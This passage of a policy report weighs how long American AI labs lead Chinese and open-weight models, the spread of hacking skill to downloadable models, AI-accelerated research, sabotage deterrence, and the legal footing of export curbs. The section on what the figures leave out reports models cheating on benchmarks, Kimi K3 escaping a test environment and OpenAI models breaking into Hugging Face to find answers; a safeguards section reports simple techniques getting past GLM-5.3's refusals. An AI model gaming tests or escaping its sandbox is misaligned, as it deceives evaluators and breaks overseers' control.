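If the stolen model sped up the rival's research by only 10%, catching up would take five years. The Americans have the same model and newer ones, so their research may speed up too. If it speeds up as much as the rival's, the rival does not catch up. The rival also needs chips to run thousands of research agents and the experiments they propose, and it may not have enough for both.

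Stolen know-how would keep its value longer. If unpublished training methods moved the rival's own research forward by four months, its lag would fall from six months to two and stay there, unless the rival was about to discover the methods itself.

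## How long a lead in AI capability lasts

A stolen model keeps its value until the thief's own models catch up, and a ban on foreign users can hold a rival back for about as long. Estimates made in 2026 put that interval at two to ten months, though the analysts mostly measured different skills, in different models, up to different dates.

### How to measure a lag

The usual method takes a score that the follower has reached and looks up when the leader first reached it. For a score s,

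lag = F(s) − L(s)

where L(s) is the first day a leading model scored s or better, and F(s) is the first day a following model did.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model on public sale to reach that level, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days.

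The estimated lead depends on the end date used. Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). That was only 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the score. On 3 December, when Raschka published the comparison, Kimi was still the best open-weight model and matched the closed frontier of 93 days earlier. A lead measured up to the date of the comparison grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. An estimate can therefore shift by a month or more depending on when the analyst makes it.

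A gap in points also does not convert into months at a fixed rate. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's capabilities index since January. OpenAI took about eight months to improve by roughly the same amount, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

### Why the estimates differ

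Epoch AI has also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on its index since 2023. CAISI has evaluated Chinese models one at a time. The main estimates for hacking come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and a later Epoch piece by Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Skill | Which models trail | Lag |
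|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | General | Chinese behind American | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 tests | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Open-weight behind closed | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
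| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | Open-weight behind closed | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | Open-weight behind closed | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing open-weight with closed models is now nearly the same as comparing China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further behind than China's Kimi.

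Timing explains part of the difference between Epoch's estimate of six to seven months and Raschka's of three. Epoch's estimate rests on scores from its hacking index, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) give in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 in March and 162 for GPT-5.5 in April. Counting back from October gives six to seven months, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after GPT-5.5. Raschka's figure also dates from a month after a new release. If both analysts had measured the lag to the release date, they would have found about four months for hacking and two for general ability.

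The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The most likely reason is that developers can train for questions they have seen. Private tests don't always produce a long lag, though. On 70 of AISI's own hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier.

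A single ranking can easily mislead, as Kimi K3 showed when it arrived in July. US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month American lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 then finished above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where users vote on which model's answer they prefer. But Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model, and users' preferences reveal little about whether a model can break into a network. A week later, government testers found K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking. On Raschka's index, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, so America still had a short lead.

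For late 2026, most of this evidence fits a lag of two to four months in general ability and four to seven months in hacking. The general figure may be too low, given the results on private benchmarks.

### How one skill reached downloadable models

The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, measures one dangerous skill. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

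| Model | Who could use it | Attempts completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Selected organisations | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Anyone who downloads it | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Anyone, once Moonshot published the weights | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable American models, as of July 2026 | Depends on the model | Up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

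Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 succeeded in one in ten attempts. That is far from mastery, but a hacker with many poorly defended targets could tolerate the failures. On a network with active defenders, each failed attempt might set off an alarm.

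The ability to write exploits took longer to spread. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that it could build complete exploits without human help, about five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but an outside test is consistent with their conclusion. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six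 releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This was easier than finding a new flaw, since a published fix shows where the flaw is.

By December AISI had built harder networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three of them. A model about as good at hacking as Mythos 5 therefore became available for download 148 days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June. AISI judged that the gap had stayed about the same since July. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, presumably the one that GPT-6.2 Astra took over in every run.

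The same order of events occurred on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks that AISI did not design. Every publicly tested model scored zero on it at the end of 2025, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved its first by the summer.

#### Safeguards after release

Safeguards made little difference once the weights were public, and several of these models had few safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking the test network. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's requests, so AISI repeated them until it complied. Simple techniques got past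 GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

Two Chinese companies did take precautions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, a short delay compared with a lag of months, and gave selected security firms early access. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, which is harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because the model never learns from that material. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for K3. The removal therefore undid only a small part of the gain since July, and someone with the weights and suitable data could try to train the missing skill back in.

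Downloading a model is also easier than running it. K3.1 Pro needs a rack of expensive chips, which a state can afford and an amateur usually can't. But according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within about a year, so amateurs may not have to wait long for similar capability.

### What the figures leave out

Cheating inflates some scores. Irregular's testers found that GLM-5.3 had cheated to get some of its correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In August, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. American models cheat too. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July for the same purpose. Cheating can therefore make the lag look shorter or longer than it is, depending on which model the testers fail to catch.

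Realistic work is harder to train for than a benchmark. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting research articles. The best closed models did well on clearly defined work like programming, while open-weight models struggled even with that. Eleven tasks with one attempt each is a small sample, but the result suggests that benchmark scores can make open-weight models look closer to the best closed models than they are.

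**Unreleased models** hide part of the American lead. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company finished a model two months before selling it, the true lag would be two months longer than the measured one. In July, OpenAI tested an unreleased prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A staged release also creates some uncertainty, because an analyst has to choose between two dates. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to its partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October.

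Chinese companies have unreleased models too. Moonshot has trained a version of K3.1 Pro that is better at hacking than the one it published, and a Chinese intelligence service could presumably ask for it. Estimates that rely on open weights may therefore understate what the Chinese state can do. Nobody outside the companies can tell which country's unreleased models are further ahead of its public ones.

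**Testers usually switch off the American models' safeguards.** UK AISI and CAISI did so to measure the most each model could do. This is the right comparison for a rival that steals the weights or finds a universal jailbreak, but an ordinary foreign customer gets much less out of Fable. Z.ai reported in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If that Fable score came from the public version, it may reflect the classifiers more than the model's ability. It would also mean a Chinese hacker had little reason to open a Claude account for this kind of work.

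Comparing single copies of AI models leaves out **computing power**. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, said that China lacked the chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model. The appearance of Kimi K3 about three weeks later counts against the claim that China couldn't develop one. But chips still limit how many copies of a model a country can run, and the United States can run far more.

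For a small team of hackers, price can matter more than national totals. A full run on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help if runs fail partly by chance, but not if the model lacks a skill it needs.

The measured gap already reflects any help Chinese developers got from distillation, which here means training their models on American models' answers. The lag would probably have been longer without it, so cutting off distillation might gain the United States more time than the current lag suggests.

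How much more would depend on the skill. The Decoder thought K3's weakness at hacking supported the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Claude. This is plausible, because American safeguards block many answers about hacking but few about ordinary programming. But Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by training it on hacking tasks in controlled environments, which requires no answers from American models, so a ban on distillation would do little to slow that kind of progress.

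### What a limit on access can buy

If the US government had denied every foreigner access to Mythos 5 from its launch, and nobody had stolen the model or got around the ban, foreigners would have gone without the skills it showed on the three networks for 148 days. On 4 November, they could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did as well on those networks. The June order actually lasted 18 days.

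Access limits delay a rival only temporarily on any one skill, but each new model starts another delay. A government that enforced them permanently could keep its rival four to seven months behind on each advance in hacking, if that gap stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra, which also solved AISI's hardest network, was already out in October. At the same lag, an open-weight model would match it between February and May 2027. This is only a rough forecast, because AISI cautioned in July that past gaps don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

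Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued on 26 June that open-weight models were already good enough to make restricting Mythos pointless. That was premature, because GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model at hacking, got only a third of the way through The Last Ones on average. By the autumn, Uren's argument was much stronger for what Mythos Preview could do in April, but it still doesn't apply to the newest closed models.

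A lead of months helps defenders only if they use the time to fix flaws. Members of Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similar models became freely available. GLM-5.3's users could no longer exploit any flaw that members had repaired by late August. However, finding a flaw doesn't repair it, and the Firefox attacks worked on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its code. Shipping such fixes sooner would protect users from attacks using any model, from any country.

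This timetable also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. China's draft export controls would make permission for open releases nearly automatic, so for now they would barely slow those releases. But the draft also requires a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, and officials could use that rule to hold back models that are unusually good at hacking. Criminals and foreign governments would then have to wait longer for models with that skill, and foreign defenders would lose a tool that Hugging Face needed in July.

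The Chinese state would not have to wait, because it could get the model from the company that built it. The measured gap between open-weight and closed models would widen while China's real position stayed the same. American officials who used that gap to judge their lead could think it was growing.

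## Whether a lead of months could be decisive

In late 2026 the best American models are probably two to four months ahead of Chinese ones in general ability and four to seven months ahead in hacking. To make such a short lead decisive, the leading country would have to do something its rival could neither survive nor undo, perhaps disabling the rival's computer networks in one attack. Or the lead might grow, because better models speed up work on the next ones, until the leader had time to build new weapons and a much stronger economy.

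### A first strike by computer

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked senators to imagine an AI company that could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers on demand. His testimony draws on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd. Among other dangers, they describe a "wonder weapon" that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. For example, a model could be so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", which leaves the victim unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own. They think governments should plan for this, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

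How long a country stays open to such an attack depends partly on who gets the model first. Suppose an attacker gets a flaw-finding model three months before the defenders do, and the defenders then need two months to find and repair the flaws. The targets stay open for

3 + 2 = 5 months.

If both sides get the model on the same day, the targets stay vulnerable for two months. Some equipment takes much longer to repair, so the table also includes a case where repairs take a year.

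| Who gets the model first | Months open if repairs take 2 months | Months open if repairs take 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker, by 3 months | 5 | 15 |
| Both at once | 2 | 12 |
| The defenders, by 3 months | 0 | 9 |

A software company that can ship a fix in weeks gains a lot from getting the model before attackers do. A power company that can shut down its control systems only once a year stays exposed for many months in every case, and would gain more from faster repairs than from early access. The figures are also based on the assumption that the attacker finds the flaws at once and the defenders find the same ones, but any flaw the defenders miss stays open longer.

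A broad ban on foreign users can leave allies exposed for longer. If a rival steals the model and a London hospital must then wait three months for permission to use it, the hospital is exposed for five months instead of two. The same arithmetic helps explain why Mythos alarmed Beijing. If China trails by four to seven months in hacking and needs two months for repairs, an American agency could exploit Chinese systems for six to nine months, minus any time China saves when American firms fix software it also uses.

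But an attacker who has found a flaw has not yet disabled anything. The attacker still has to reach the machines that matter, learn how they control physical equipment, and hit enough of them at the same moment. To prevent retaliation, the attack has to work almost everywhere. Suppose the victim could strike back from any of 50 separate networks, and the attack on each has a 95% chance of success. The chance that every attack succeeds is

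0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08,

and on average two or three networks survive. Even at 99% per network, the chance of complete success is only about 60%. If all 50 networks ran the same flawed software, the attacks might succeed or fail together, which would improve the attacker's odds. But then a single repair could also ruin the plan.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) expects AI to outperform people more clearly in hacking than in other parts of war, but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. He points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use its full arsenal. He also argues that no AI can reliably get around an air gap, the physical separation of a system from outside networks. That is somewhat too reassuring, because the Stuxnet worm damaged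 centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear plant more than 15 years ago, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB drive. But such an operation needs access to the site and long preparation, and would be very hard to repeat at hundreds of sites on the same day.

A country hit by a successful cyber strike would still have its nuclear missiles. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the prospect of AI superweapons very seriously, but they classify a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure as "subnuclear dominance", an advantage that lets a state subdue opponents but leaves nuclear deterrence in place. They reserve "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that removes nuclear deterrence, for example through sensors that reveal every missile submarine or defences that stop every missile.

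Weisiger thinks no rational government would try to disarm a nuclear power as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would make them easy to find. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates how that might happen. If by 2030 AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster, then by 2040 the field would have advanced by a century's worth of ordinary work, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment.

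That example takes a decade, but at the same tenfold pace, a four-month lead equals 40 months of ordinary research. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison involved a gap of 20 to 30 years. Gaining 20 years in four months would require research to run at 60 times the ordinary pace, and the leader would still have to build and install the new equipment. A lead of two or three years at the tenfold pace would match the Gulf War gap, so Aschenbrenner's longer figures are much easier to defend than his claim that months could be enough.

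### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead of months might become a lead of years if AI speeds up AI research more for the leader than for its rival. The best public evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees.

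METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects the figures.

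| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Calculation including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

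METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI still cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

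Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could "accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, documents about Anthropic's methods could be very valuable to a rival even if it never obtained a model. The benchmarks are also becoming less informative as models approach the top scores, and METR is unsure how well the results apply to less tidy work.

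In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models Anthropic had by 15 July might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the result implies a much larger gain for individual researchers. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so she estimates that they must now be arriving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting through four to nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find, and after allowing for this, Cotra (2026) estimates in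 *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers are getting through about ten times as much work, though the figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times as much.

Cotra says that if this acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson is less sure. He expects full automation of AI research sooner than he used to, but thinks progress after that "could go either way". He thinks the METR result is evidence against the idea that a shortage of chips would block any speed-up from extra labour, but adds that the shortage could still take effect a bit later (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

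#### Whether the leader pulls away

Faster research at an American company lengthens its lead only if Chinese research speeds up less. Suppose a rival starts four months behind, and count progress in units of what it achieves in a month at its old pace. If the leader now advances a units a month and the rival b, then after a year the rival's lag is

(4 + 12 × (a − b)) ÷ b months.

| Leader's pace (a) | Rival's pace (b) | Rival's lag after a year |
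|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | About 7 months |
| 2 | 2 | 2 months |

When both double their pace, the difference in ability stays the same but the rival covers it in half the time.

Public models show no sign of the 16-month case. The acceleration METR measured began about a year ago, yet AISI judged in December that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had stayed about the same since July. Chinese developers therefore seem to have sped up too, perhaps by using American models' answers. METR also saw data on models that Anthropic has not released, so a growing lead could exist inside the company without appearing in public comparisons.

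#### What a thief would need to repeat it

Anthropic's gain came from a model working with its engineers, its unpublished methods and a very large number of chips. Karthik Tadepalli argues that the chips deserve more of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but a company also uses chips to run experiments, and one whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more. Counting these chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

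pace of software progress ∝ L⁰·⁵⁵ × C⁰·⁴⁵,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Under this formula, a company could double its pace with about 3.5 times as much labour and the same chips. It could also double it with twice the labour and twice the chips. In the second case, a thief who got the extra labour from a stolen model but had no extra chips would speed up by only about 46%.

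The United States has about nine times China's computing power. If Chinese researchers had the same amount of labour as the Americans and a ninth of the chips for experiments, the formula puts their pace at

(1/9)⁰·⁴⁵ ≈ 0.37

of the American pace. They would need about six times as much research labour to make up the difference. But AI researchers run on chips as well, so adding them would leave fewer for the experiments.

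The comparison is rough because Beijing could concentrate its chips on one project, while American companies divide theirs among competitors and paying customers. A follower can also copy ideas that others have tested, which presumably helps explain how Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier. Copying would help China much less once it had caught up.

A stolen model could therefore set off the same growth in China only if it could do most of the research with little human direction and needed far fewer experiments than today's research does. China would also have to keep up the faster pace while American companies used newer models and more chips. METR's evidence suggests that current models don't meet the first condition, though they may before long.

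A Chinese laboratory that buys access to an American model, rather than stealing it, gets research labour that runs on American chips and can keep its own chips for experiments. This is a good reason to refuse service to Chinese AI developers, but much less of a reason to refuse a British hospital.

### How quickly institutions put AI to use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the idea of a decisive lead rests on a misunderstanding of how technology makes countries powerful. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions were those that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. Spreading a technology this widely requires educating and training large numbers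 of people. In a South China Morning Post interview, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says he expects the contest over AI to be a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea to AI. They distinguish between inventing better models, building useful products from them, and adopting those products, which each move at their own speed. They argue that where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. They also think benchmark scores poorly predict economic effects. On this view, a rival that is four months behind in models but two years ahead in putting them to work is better placed.

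Many of the national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed also considered adoption decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone who sits down to a feast with his jaw wired shut. Pruet and colleagues note that factories first used electricity as a direct substitute for their central source of mechanical power, and that getting much more out of it required reorganising the work. Mitre likewise told the Senate that the advantage in military history goes to those who adopt a technology well over those who invent it first, though he also warned about wonder weapons.

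Agents may shorten the delay in adoption by doing some of the work themselves. An agent can read an organisation's manuals, use its existing software and rewrite its old code, so the organisation doesn't have to retrain everyone first. Armed forces may also accept risks that a bank or hospital would not. An essay in Lawfare argues that military AI isn't following the private sector's pattern. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk, yet less than 24 hours later the US military reportedly used Claude as it began operations in Iran. The case shows that a military can depend on a model more than its leaders would like, but not how much the model improved the operation.

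The speed of adoption varies greatly with the task. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI whom Rodriguez interviewed, expects cyberwarfare to adopt AI fastest because it already takes place on computers and needs no supply lines. He calls the US-China contest an "adoption competition" and notes that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. A hacking unit or an AI laboratory can switch to a new model within days, but a navy can't replace its submarines that quickly.

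The enemy also adapts. In Ukraine, Weisiger writes, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting. He expects any system that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target, so a country would need to keep replacing its AI-controlled weapons during a war. Winning on the battlefield also doesn't guarantee control afterwards, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

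Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power without decades of adoption, but their history fits poorly with the claim that a lead of months could be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not prevent the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. American leaders had few bombs at first and chose not to start a preventive war. A government with a four-month lead in AI would have to recognise its advantage, trust an untested weapon and decide to use it before the lead ran out.

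If Ding is right, Washington should worry less about a Chinese company getting one model than about American and allied institutions being slow to use the models they have. Keeping American models out of Chinese factories and offices could slow adoption there, but not by much as long as good Chinese models are cheap and freely available. Cutting off allied businesses would slow adoption in countries that Washington wants on its side.

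### Whether a rival would sabotage the leader

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a rival would stand by while another country approached superintelligence. The leading country could threaten the rival's survival if it succeeded, or endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI, so the rival would have reason to sabotage the project. It could spy on the project, secretly damage its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or, at the extreme, bomb them.

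*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each power holds back because it expects the others to sabotage any bid for dominance. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position, since data centres are fairly easy to disrupt. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that governments make clear which actions would trigger which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what those data centres are doing.

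*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes protecting weights and chips mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states. It expects the threat of sabotage to restrain a power like China. Even if a government could not prevent the theft of a model, it could still stop the thief from turning it into superintelligence by attacking the large computing clusters that the work would need. Sabotage would be far less useful against a hacking unit that ran a stolen model on a few servers.

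*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this kind of deterrence has some value but risks military escalation. If companies made their data centres very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, the threat would depend on missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper also argues that deterrence would probably slow the most advanced projects without stopping them permanently.

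Another weakness of deterrence is that it works only if a rival can tell when a project has become dangerous. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, to produce an estimate ranging from 1.3 to 3. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so the rival might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If research did speed up sharply, the rival would also have less time to decide.

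The danger of provoking a rival comes partly from the belief that a lead would be decisive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's exercises who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures. Chinese officials with the same belief might reach the same conclusion. If US officials think a 3% chance of permanent Chinese domination justifies great expense, Chinese officials could decide that the same chance of permanent American domination justifies sabotage. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously discussed a similar step, crippling China's nuclear programme.

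The June order does not seem to have had that effect, and the two governments still set up their channel for AI incidents in September. China lost little from the order because Anthropic already didn't sell its models there. China would have much more to fear if American companies kept their best models secret, used them to speed up research and told the public that the winner would dominate the world. Restrictions on chips could also alarm China more than losing access to a chatbot, since they affect whether it can catch up.

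*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States prepare to withstand an AI-armed rival by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Faster software repairs and spare equipment for the power grid would fit this approach, and they would help whether an attacker used a stolen American model or a Chinese one. Beijing would have little reason to see either as a threat. It would have more reason to fear missile defences, because a country that could stop a retaliatory strike would have less to lose by attacking first.

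## Whether law and technology can cut off foreign users

A lead of a few months is worth protecting only if a government can keep foreigners away from the model while the lead lasts. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on an untested reading of export law, and Anthropic had no way to apply the order to foreigners alone.

### The legal basis of the June letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular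 item. BIS can do this when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

To defend the letter in court, the government would have had to show that:

- the export regulations cover the model;
- using the model over the internet counts as exporting it;
- a rule about military intelligence in certain countries can justify a ban on foreigners everywhere;
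- the department followed the procedure the law requires.

The regulations cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also didn't name the controlled items that Fable or Mythos would help anyone make.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, and it capped chip exports to many countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nobody ever enforced it. The administration promised a replacement without defining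 it, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Lutnick therefore had no listed control on weights to cite when he wrote to Anthropic 13 months after the announcement.

#### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

A Fable user sends prompts and receives answers, but never gets the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June.

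The government could reply that a model's answers gradually reveal the model, since a rival that collects millions of them can train an imitation. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code to the source, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code. The comparison isn't perfect, because Chinese companies have already used American models' answers to train their own models on a large scale. But the government's argument is much stronger against a company that sends millions of prompts than against a lawyer in Toronto who sends a few dozen.

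If some individual answers are controlled technology, as Rozenshtein suggests, that might justify banning those answers. It is a weaker justification for banning the whole model, and Lutnick's letter did not mention answers.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer powers by letting it require a licence before a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network. BIS could then, for example, stop a Chinese company from renting controlled chips in an overseas data centre. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the bill tracker The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still there in August, according to another tracker, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. Like the bill on distillation, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

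Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power today. But legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already has, so the bill is not conclusive. Even if it passes, it covers only controlled items, so BIS would still have to establish that a model is one.

#### The order's breadth and the missing review

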